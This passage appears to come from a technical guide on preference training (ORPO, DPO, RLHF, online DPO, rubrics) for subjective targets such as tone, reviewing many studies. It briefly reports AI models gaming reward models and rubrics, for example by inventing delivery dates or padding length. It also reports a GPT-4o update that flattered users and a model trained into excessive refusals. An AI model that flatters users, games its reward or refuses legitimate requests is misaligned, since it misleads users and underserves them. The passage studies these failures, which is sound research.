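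Zhao and colleagues found similar problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They had it write five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. After one pass, DPO raised its adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 38.0%, while ORPO left it at 22.9%. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO for a different setting, and the model could learn little from SFT on its own answers. But Zhao and colleagues also added an SFT term to a length-averaged version of DPO, and the win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9%. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, however, an SFT term protected the model from harmful displacement, so leaving it out is a disadvantage in some cases.

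Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied ORPO's log OR by a parameter β, as DPO does with its log-ratios. A smaller β makes the penalty fade more slowly as the gap between the responses grows. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7 points on summaries of Reddit posts.

The SFT stage that ORPO was meant to eliminate also needed little data. After SFT on roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, or 5–10% of a set of 208,000, the preference methods reached at least 95% of the score they had with the full set.

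### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses under the same conditions. Four, including DPO, IPO and ORPO, are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise and push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, regardless of the gap.

ASFT is a pointwise method closely related to ORPO. Its preference loss consists of the first two parts of the expression above, −log P⁺ − log(1 − P⁻). If P⁺ is 0.4 and P⁻ is 0.01, the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The ORPO penalty is then only 0.015, but the ASFT loss is 0.926, nearly all of it because P⁺ is below 1. In the experiment with a separate SFT stage, ASFT scored 16.4%, against 24.1% for the ORPO penalty.

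The same split appeared across all eight methods in Llama 3.1 8B. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference on every measure. The same separation appeared in Mistral 7B. Using odds instead of DPO's ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference, so Hong and colleagues' case for odds now depends on one-stage training.

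The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses didn't appear everywhere. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. On Reddit summaries, adding preference training mattered far more than the choice of method. The SFT model that all eight methods started from won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, although it had trained on preferred summaries. After preference training, seven of the methods won between 90% and 93%, and ASFT won 87%.

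Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's limited capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt without changing their order. The two kinds of loss would then differ mainly on moderately difficult tasks, because easy tasks leave capacity unused and neither loss works well on very hard ones. Their small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. The study also used fixed datasets and, outside mathematics, LLM judges of general helpfulness, and it didn't test tone or empathy separately.

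### ORPO in late 2026

ORPO is still easy to run, but TRL, Hugging Face's library and the most widely used one, moved it from the main part to the experimental part between early 2025 and mid-2026 (Hugging Face, *ORPO Trainer*). The trainer sets λ to 0.1 by default but calls it "beta", which makes it easy to confuse with the β of DPO and the one that Gorbatovski and colleagues added.

Other libraries for fine-tuning open models also support ORPO. Unsloth's *偏好优化训练* ("Preference optimisation training") links to an ORPO notebook for Llama 3 8B, and EasyDeL's *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) Trainer* gives an example for Llama 3.1 8B. An older guide, Swift's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, shows how to train an adapter for Llama 3 8B in about 40 GB of memory, which fits on a single large GPU.

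Researchers have used ORPO to train models for both therapy dialogue and exact response length. Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers of a requested length, measured for example in characters or seconds of speech. SFT produced most of the improvement, cutting the average deviation from 108% to 6.05%. They then trained separate copies of the SFT model with ORPO, DPO and PPO. ORPO reduced the deviation to 3.12% and DPO to 4.64%, while PPO, which trained on a quarter as many examples, raised it to 7.16%.

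Schenke and Baumann used the full ORPO loss after SFT, the combination that did badly for Gorbatovski and colleagues. The target behaviour may explain the difference in results. Every chosen response had exactly the requested length, so further imitation was useful, and a program could check the result. Friendliness in customer replies has no such exact target.

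## Whether DPO and ORPO do the same as RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, so people often describe DPO as RLHF without the reinforcement learning. This description is accurate only under conditions that real training seldom meets. ORPO was not derived from the RLHF objective and shares only the use of preference data with RLHF.

### What the equivalence needs

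*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy model can represent the same set of reward functions, the policy model can represent the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss, and both methods reach their optimum.

The proof holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO and RLHF fit the same Bradley-Terry loss to the same pairs, so they make the same error if preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters for the stronger claim that the resulting policy maximises what people want.

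A more serious problem is that the model may not be able to represent the optimum. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't set the probability of each response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely, and any change that makes A more likely makes B less likely.

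Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people choose A 73% of the time, as the scores predict. DPO can fit this only by raising θ. With β = 10, θ rises to about 0.1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. B is the best reply but is now the least likely, and the average true score has fallen from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 1.02. Even unlimited comparisons in these proportions wouldn't remove DPO's error. However, the example doesn't show how often this happens in real models, which have billions of weights.

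The reward model can be the weak part instead. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method does better with unlimited data:

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true scores | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
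| Reward model can't | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

### Responses that the pairs don't cover

Suppose that a model answers complaints about late parcels with a warm reply, a curt reply or, rarely, a promise of a refund that the company doesn't offer. The only preference pair has the warm reply as chosen and the curt one as rejected. Two very different policies fit it equally well:

| | Warm | Curt | False refund | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | KL divergence from reference |
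|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.490 | 0.62 |
| Policy 2 | 0.097 | 0.001 | 0.902 | 0.490 | 3.27 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of warm to curt replies. That ratio is 97 to 1 under both policies, so a customer service assistant that promises false refunds nine times out of ten gets the same loss as one that doesn't.

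In RLHF, the policy generates replies during training. If false refunds become common, the reward model scores them and the KL penalty grows. That helps only if the reward model's scores are roughly right. RLHF would also produce Policy 2 if the reward model scored the false refund 0.54 above the warm reply, equivalent to a prediction that 63% of people would prefer the false refund. A reward model that was not trained on such replies could easily make that mistake.

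Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used a more extreme example, in which the reference model never writes the third response. A policy that writes it 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss, whereas in RLHF the KL penalty for writing it at all would be infinite. They also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors, but the KL penalty kept PPO from learning them.

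Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that the three-response example needs unanimous preferences and arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They proved a similar result without these assumptions. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy might favour. RLHF needs the data to cover only responses favoured by policies close to the reference model, because its penalty, measured on fresh samples, keeps the policy close to that model. Song and colleagues then added such a penalty to DPO, using new, unlabelled samples. The hybrid outperformed ordinary DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on AlpacaEval 2.0.

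Likelihood displacement is sometimes a sign of success. If a dataset contains only mediocre responses, a model may generalise from the pairs and give more probability to a better response outside the data, which makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. Song and colleagues showed that DPO should behave this way in such cases.

### Why ORPO has no equivalence

DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, whereas ORPO doesn't maximise any stated reward. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that ORPO's odds score, unlike DPO's score, isn't derived from a reinforcement learning objective, and that ORPO has no explicit term that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

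In the earlier worked example, average token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 gave an ORPO loss of 0.966. That loss doesn't depend on what the model was like before training. The same policy's DPO loss could be above or below 0.693, depending on how strongly the reference model favoured the chosen response. Starting ORPO from a formal model instead of a chatty one changes where training begins, but not which policy has the lowest loss.

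The missing derivation doesn't by itself make ORPO's results worse. With a separate SFT stage, the odds-ratio penalty matched DPO in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. But theorems about RLHF, including guarantees about staying near the reference model, don't apply to ORPO.

### Offline and on-policy training

DPO and ORPO normally train offline, on a fixed set of responses that often come from other models or from an earlier version of the same model. PPO and GRPO train on-policy, on responses that the current policy has just generated. GRPO scores a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

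Online DPO is in between. It repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model or an LLM judge scores them.
3. The best and worst become a preference pair.
4. The policy takes a DPO training step on that pair.

In the semi-online version, the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights only every few steps, so it can generate many responses in parallel. Either way, the developer again needs something to score responses, and avoiding that was one of DPO's main attractions.

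Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did slightly better than PPO on summaries. A year later, Xu and colleagues argued that researchers had been running PPO with poor settings. They raised PPO's score on introductory programming problems from 18.0% to 44.4% by normalising the training signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model. SFT alone had scored 38.6%.

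With these settings, PPO beat DPO on every task tested. In dialogues from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On competition programming, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. The gap was modest in dialogue, the more subjective task, and much larger in programming, where a program could check the answers and give PPO a nearly perfect reward signal.

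Much of DPO's poor performance came from training on other models' responses. On a safety dataset, a model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from that dataset raised the figure to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. PPO scored about the same, at 99.5%, but its answers were more helpful.

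Later work suggests that the freshness of the responses matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real users' requests to ChatGPT. The same reward model supplied the preferences in every run. The table gives scores on two tests of open-ended requests with different LLM judges:

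| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 as judge) | ArenaHard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO came first on one test and GRPO on the other, and offline DPO was well behind both. The comparison used only one starting model, and LLM judges did all the scoring. Shi and colleagues proved that even with fresh samples, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF when the policy can't represent the optimum.

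### When judging is simpler than generating

The advantage of online training is puzzling, because the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly. Its scores for new responses add no information about what people want. If anything, some of the information in the pairs is lost when the reward model is trained.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same SFT model on the same pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the best with the worst according to the reward model. They used the same loss and settings for both, so only the training data differed. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, and a round of it also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

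They then tested several explanations for the gap. A second pass of offline DPO didn't close it, so extra training wasn't the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped online DPO, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. They also drew all the original pairs from the SFT model, to test whether reward models make better use of varied data. With those pairs, online DPO starting from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO, but a round of online DPO still improved the model that had finished offline DPO.

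The explanation they favour is that a good judge can be simpler than a good writer. One of their illustrations is a maze. To recognise a good route, a network only has to learn that the route should reach the exit without crossing a wall. To produce one, it has to know which way to turn in every cell. Their argument for fine-tuning has four steps:

1. For many tasks, the rule that scores a finished response is simpler than the policy that writes good ones.
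2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when the network is large.
3. A limited set of pairs can therefore produce a fairly accurate reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all of them.

DPO also defines a reward, but it builds it from the probability of every token, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole text at the end. With DPO, the policy's probabilities for the first word must already reflect how good the possible continuations are.

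Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the size of the policy. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would vanish where judging isn't simpler than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, online DPO gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when they scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human summary, because a judge could calculate that overlap only by knowing the human summary.

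Shi and colleagues provide some theoretical support, using a task in which only k of a response's d features affect its true score. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model designed to identify a few relevant features can achieve an error of roughly (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n for DPO and 69/n for the reward model, ignoring constants.

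The explanation is still a hypothesis. All the experiments were on summaries, and the two-word task differs from ordinary summarising in many ways besides the difficulty of judging. The explanation also concerns what networks learn from limited data, not whether people find judging easier than writing. It implies that the benefit of a separate reward model should vary across subjective targets. A model that can already write cheerfully on request has little left to learn about doing so, so a separate reward model may add little. It may help more with a long comic story, where the opening has to prepare for the ending.

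### Which responses get compared

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the choice of responses to compare needn't affect the optimum. Without that assumption it can change which reply wins. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this for IPO, the variant of DPO that gives the gap between two responses a target. IPO's optimal policy is

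π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(w(y)/τ)

where w(y) is how often people prefer y, on average, to the responses sampled for comparison.

Suppose 60% of customers like a joking reply best, the other 40% like it least, and 90% of all customers prefer a serious reply to a curt one. If the three replies are equally common in the comparisons and in the reference model, a model trained with IPO at τ = 0.1 gives the serious reply 56% of the time and the joking one 40%, even though most customers prefer the joking reply to either alternative. If the customers and the reference model stay the same but curt replies make up only 10% of the comparison samples and the other two 45% each, the trained model gives the joking reply 62% of the time and the serious one 34%.

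Chen and colleagues then considered repeated training, in which each new policy supplies the next round's responses and perhaps the next reference model. Hugging Face's TRL library supports such loops. The policy can keep oscillating between replies if preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto the top reply if preferences have a consistent order, even when people prefer that reply only slightly. A fixed reference model prevents a complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated. Training is more stable with smaller updates and some older data mixed in.

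They found both patterns in simulations with preferences based on human ratings of four responses per prompt, and reported similar behaviour for DPO. These simulations were calculations with the update formulas, not training runs on language models. Still, the results show a drawback of on-policy training that win rates don't measure, which matters most when a developer wants many different good replies.

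### Rewards for subjective targets

No program can check whether a reply is kind, so both reinforcement learning and online DPO rely on reward models, LLM judges and written rubrics instead. A policy can learn to exploit any of these.

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, used a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which overrated long responses. The policy's responses generally grew longer during online training. To compensate, the researchers adjusted the scores for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Training only on open-ended requests also cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed in maths problems whose answers could be checked automatically, accuracy rose to 57.3% and scores on open-ended requests improved slightly.

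User feedback can cause similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had led the model to flatter users. The company said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A developer using an LLM judge can change the standard by rewriting the judge's instructions, without collecting new labels. But the policy then learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, such as the length and apparent detail that led GPT-4 to approve the rambling essay reply in the first DPO experiments.

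A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria. For the late parcel, a reply might get two points for giving a delivery date, one for apologising and one for avoiding jargon. An LLM checks each criterion, and the total is the reward. This makes the standard easier to inspect and correct, but a policy could get the two points by inventing a date. A rubric also omits whatever nobody has put into words. For the crowd-rated stories studied by Spangher and colleagues, that was 43% of the predictable preference.

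Offline DPO avoids some of this, because the policy can't try out new responses on the judge. But if the judge that labelled the pairs favours long answers, the data already contains that preference. Xu and colleagues proved that any policy RLHF reaches by exploiting errors in its reward model also minimises the DPO loss on the same pairs.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used rubrics to train Kimi K2 in 2025. For tasks without an automatic check, the model compared its own responses in pairs against written criteria such as clarity and conversational fluency. Other rules, meant to prevent exploitation, prohibited opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the response was good. Moonshot warned that the rubric might favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective.

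## The argument that comparisons suit subjective targets better

Vendors who recommend preference pairs for tone or humour usually give a one-line reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, come closer to a full argument. They trained a small chat model for Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, using SFT and then DPO. They explain that open-ended writing rarely has one best answer, and that preference training teaches a model "a standard of relative quality" instead of one target to imitate. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

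1. A subjective task has no single right answer.
2. People can judge answers better, or more cheaply, than they can write them.
3. People are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they score one.
4. Comparisons teach a model a standard, whereas demonstrations teach it particular wording.

### No single answer is right

Subjective tasks have more than one good reply almost by definition, but that isn't a reason to avoid SFT. SFT pushes a model towards a single reply only when the data contain a single reply. OpenAI's guide lists two chosen answers to the question "How do I review your product?", one of which sends the customer to the account dashboard and the other to the product page. A developer could use both as demonstrations, and SFT would teach the model to write either. Replies to similar questions also add variety, as Amin and colleagues found with paraphrased prompts.

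One advantage of pairs is that DPO can preserve variety the reference model already has, whereas with SFT the developer has to supply it. Suppose the reference model writes four good replies about a late parcel equally often, and customers who compare two of them split evenly. DPO's loss is then lowest when the relative probability of those two replies stays the same as in the reference model, so the trained model still writes both equally often. SFT on one of the two would push the other's probability towards zero.

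But this works only if the labels reflect the tie. The standard DPO loss has no label for "equally good", so a labeller who can't decide between two replies still has to mark one as rejected. Random choices cancel out over many similar pairs, but a slight habit, such as picking the longer reply when in doubt, doesn't.

### Judging is easier than writing

Few people could have demonstrated the simulated backflip. With prose, demonstrations and comparisons differ mostly in price. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. The same writers received $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs of excerpts, or $7.50 per pair, a tenth of the price of an excerpt. Comparisons of style cost $10 each because the judges also had to read a passage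 by the original author. Three writers judged each pair, so the quality judgements cost $22.50 per pair, still less than a third of the price of an excerpt.

The price of writing matters only if somebody has to write the examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested what SFT can do when good examples already exist. The task was to imitate the style and voice of acclaimed authors, and the researchers proceeded as follows:

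1. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt.
3. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o with SFT, using the descriptions as prompts and the excerpts as targets.
4. Each tuned model wrote one new excerpt from a description. The researchers had kept the matching original out of the training data.

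Nobody wrote a demonstration for this purpose or compared any responses for the training. Even the prompts came from a model. The tuned models competed with the creative-writing graduates, who had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. In a separate round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt, without any training. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from a model. The table shows how often they chose the model's excerpt over the human one:

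| | Style, trained writers | Quality, trained writers | Style, general readers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. Its ratio of 8.16 for style among trained writers corresponds to a win rate of 74%, because the ratio is the model's odds of winning (2.86 to 1) divided by the human's (1 to 2.86). The first row of the table shows the published ratios converted to win rates in the same way.

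This is strong evidence that SFT can work for a subjective target. Literary style has no single correct answer, and professionally trained judges preferred the results to work by their peers. One weakness is that the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the tuned ones came from one model and covered 30, with only one excerpt per author. Another is that Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't try preference training, so DPO might have done as well or better.

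Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, and the imitations weren't noticeably better for authors with more published text. The price was low because the authors had already written the training text. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training on their books for this purpose should not count as fair use under US copyright law. A company with years of well-written support emails could do the same without the legal problem. A company inventing a new voice has no such archive, so it would also have to pay for the writing.

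### Comparisons are steadier than scores

Psychologists made this argument long before there were language models. Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that each specimen produces some reaction in the observer, which he called a discriminal process, and that the observer prefers the specimen with the stronger reaction. The reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

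P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / σ)

where s_A and s_B are the average reactions, σ is the spread of the difference between them and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% preference implies a gap of 0.52σ, and a 90% preference a gap of 1.28σ. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form with the logistic function in place of Φ, so reward models and DPO rest on much the same idea. Looking back on this work, Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called its unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of consistency, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

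Another problem with scores is that people use the same scale differently. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) mentions evaluators who habitually give inflated or conservative scores, and whose habits may change over time. Comparisons avoid this problem because a generous judge and a harsh one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea unusually well, though on paintings instead of text. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 works on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5, then rested for two days before comparing pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. The experts used the scale very differently. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65,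 and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

The experts agreed more when making comparisons than when giving scores. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. They also converted the scores into implied choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons but only 28.7% of the implied ones. The advantage of comparisons was greatest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration, as would be expected if comparisons suit subjective targets better.

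The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on scores. For the same money, the researchers could have hired about 15 times as many people to give scores, and averaging those scores might have removed much of the noise. They found that comparisons kept their advantage when both methods had equal numbers of judgements or judges, but they did not test equal time. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains that a comparison is usually less noisy than a score but provides at most one bit of information, whereas a score on a five-point scale can provide up to 2.3. Comparisons are therefore better only if scores are noisy enough.

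LLM judges show a similar pattern. *QuRating* (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the writing style of a set of documents and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched a human one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The result was 0.79 when the model compared documents in pairs and 0.61 when it scored them one at a time. The test used only 45 pairs and a model that is now very old.

Even when comparisons are more consistent than scores, judges may still not agree very much. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The first row below comes from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) and provides a contrast with matters of taste, since its three annotators made comparisons that the paper calls objectively decidable. The other rows come from the painting study and from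 the first round of the author-style study, which used the prompted models.

| Judges and question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Annotators, decidable comparisons | 0.71 |
| Trained writers, closeness to an author's style | 0.58 |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 0.41 |
| Painting experts, all five aspects | 0.37 |
| General readers, closeness to an author's style | 0.10 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 0.08 |

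The studies used different sets of labels, so small differences between rows mean little. But the general readers' agreement on which excerpt was better written was barely above chance. Agreement also falls when the two answers are close. In *Aya Model* (2024), GPT-4's choices between pairs of English answers matched people's 82% and 86% of the time when the Aya model was compared with two weaker models, but only 64% when it was compared with a close variant of itself. This affects developers refining an existing tone, since their pairs are mostly close.

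Judges who often disagree with one another can still be individually consistent. When the painting experts saw the same pair again, they gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time, and their choices formed cycles or similar contradictions in less than 5% of triples. Their tastes were fairly stable but differed from one another's, and a better question format can't remove that difference.

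Comparing responses can also change which qualities people judge. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses individually and, separately, scored both responses in a pair side by side. The two procedures disagreed about which response was better in 58% of 500 cases, which the paper attributes to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that comparisons can magnify subtle and often unimportant differences in tone or style. That may help a developer who wants to train tone, but one who wants empathy could end up rewarding the more gushing reply.

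Even if comparisons were always steadier than scores, that would be an argument against using scores, and ordinary SFT doesn't use them. It trains on demonstrations, whose quality depends on how well the writer meets the standard. The steadiness of scores matters to SFT only when a developer uses them to choose which answers to imitate, and that developer could choose by comparison instead and still train with SFT.

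### Comparisons convey a standard

The claim that pairs teach a standard while demonstrations teach wording is the hardest part of the argument to establish. The formulas don't show whether it is true, because both losses depend on the probabilities of particular texts and neither contains a standard of warmth or wit. A model that learns such a standard learns it from what many examples have in common. This can happen with either method, although the rejected answers may make it easier to tell which features matter.

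The author-style study counts against the claim about demonstrations. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared each tuned model's excerpt with the author's original using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, and the researchers found no passages copied from the training data. Readers still recognised the style, so the models had evidently learned something from the demonstrations that they could apply to new content.

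Li and colleagues provide weak evidence for this argument. They scored their model out of 3 on about 300 prompts, before and after DPO. Writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 and open-ended questions from 2.695 to 2.735, while mathematical reasoning hardly changed and knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. They conclude that preference training helps most where people can tell good answers from bad but can't list the good ones. However, their pairs targeted writing, along with following instructions and safety, so an improvement in writing was to be expected. They also didn't compare DPO with more SFT on good writing.

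Another of their results suggests that wording matters a great deal in DPO. Li and colleagues tried two kinds of chosen answer to unsafe requests: refusals written by people, and refusals the SFT model wrote when instructed to refuse. Both meet the same standard, but the human refusals had low probability under the SFT model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other things it had learned. The model's own refusals didn't cause these problems. If the model learned only a standard from the pairs, the choice of refusals should have made little difference.

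A developer could test the premise by changing the wording of the training data while keeping the standard the same. They would rephrase every answer in a set of preference pairs and check that judges still prefer the chosen answers by the same margin. They would then train two models with DPO, one on each version of the pairs, and two with SFT, one on each version's chosen answers alone. If the premise is right, the two DPO models should write similarly, while each SFT model should favour the phrases in its own data. If the DPO models differ from each other as much as the SFT models do, the premise is wrong.

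Unfamiliar situations would provide a second test. Suppose a company trains a DPO model and an SFT model on cheerful replies about parcels and refunds, and a customer then writes to close her late husband's account. A model that had learned a standard of warmth would leave out the exclamation marks, whereas one that had learned wording would keep them. If the premise is right, DPO's lead over SFT should be larger for such messages than for those about parcels. Better overall performance from the DPO model wouldn't be enough, because it could have many other causes.

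DPO could easily fail this test with the Good Vibes Corp data. If the friendly answers are full of emojis and the curt ones have none, the pairs fit the rule "use emojis" just as well as "be warm".

### Splitting an annotation budget

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The runs used between 100 and 20,000 examples on each of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and the rest were comparison pairs for DPO.

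With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best mix contained more preference pairs than demonstrations, often about three to one. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% share of demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share.

Applying DPO directly to a pretrained model, without any demonstrations first, brought little or no improvement in the smaller models. In the larger ones, it helped with summaries and instructions only when there was plenty of data. The results were worst in mathematics, because the pretrained model tended to answer in a word or phrase and DPO didn't teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely fixed this and improved mathematics scores by 15–20%. Summaries and instructions benefited more gradually from those first demonstrations.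 These results support OpenAI's advice to run SFT first so that DPO has less to change.

All of this assumes that a demonstration and a pair cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human work they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so judging may be hardly any cheaper than writing. For literary prose, writing costs $75 and judging $7.50. The saving apparently depends on how long the writing is and how much skill it takes, so it is probably small for a two-sentence reply about a parcel.

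They then simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. In most cases, the best plan was still to start with some SFT and spend more on comparison pairs. Spending most of the money on SFT was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. But the simulations covered mathematics and precise instructions, both of which a program can check, so they are weak evidence about the cost of teaching tone.

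The tasks closer to a subjective target have a different weakness. The summary data came from the same two groups of people as in Stiennon and colleagues' study, so the advantage of pairs may again be partly due to more careful annotators. GPT-4o judged both the summaries and the helpful answers. Raghavendra and colleagues also started from pretrained models, whereas most developers start from a model that can already hold a conversation, so the threshold of 1,000 examples might be quite different for a firm that only wants to adjust an assistant's manner.

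### Turning demonstrations into pairs

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of data. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced a method called DITTO that makes pairs from fewer than ten demonstrations. It assumes that anything the user wrote is better, by the user's own standard, than anything the model would write. The procedure is:

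1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have the model write several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Form pairs with the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's attempt as the rejected one.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's attempts, and 20% compare one with attempts from earlier rounds. The remaining 10% compare later attempts with earlier ones, on the assumption that the model is improving.

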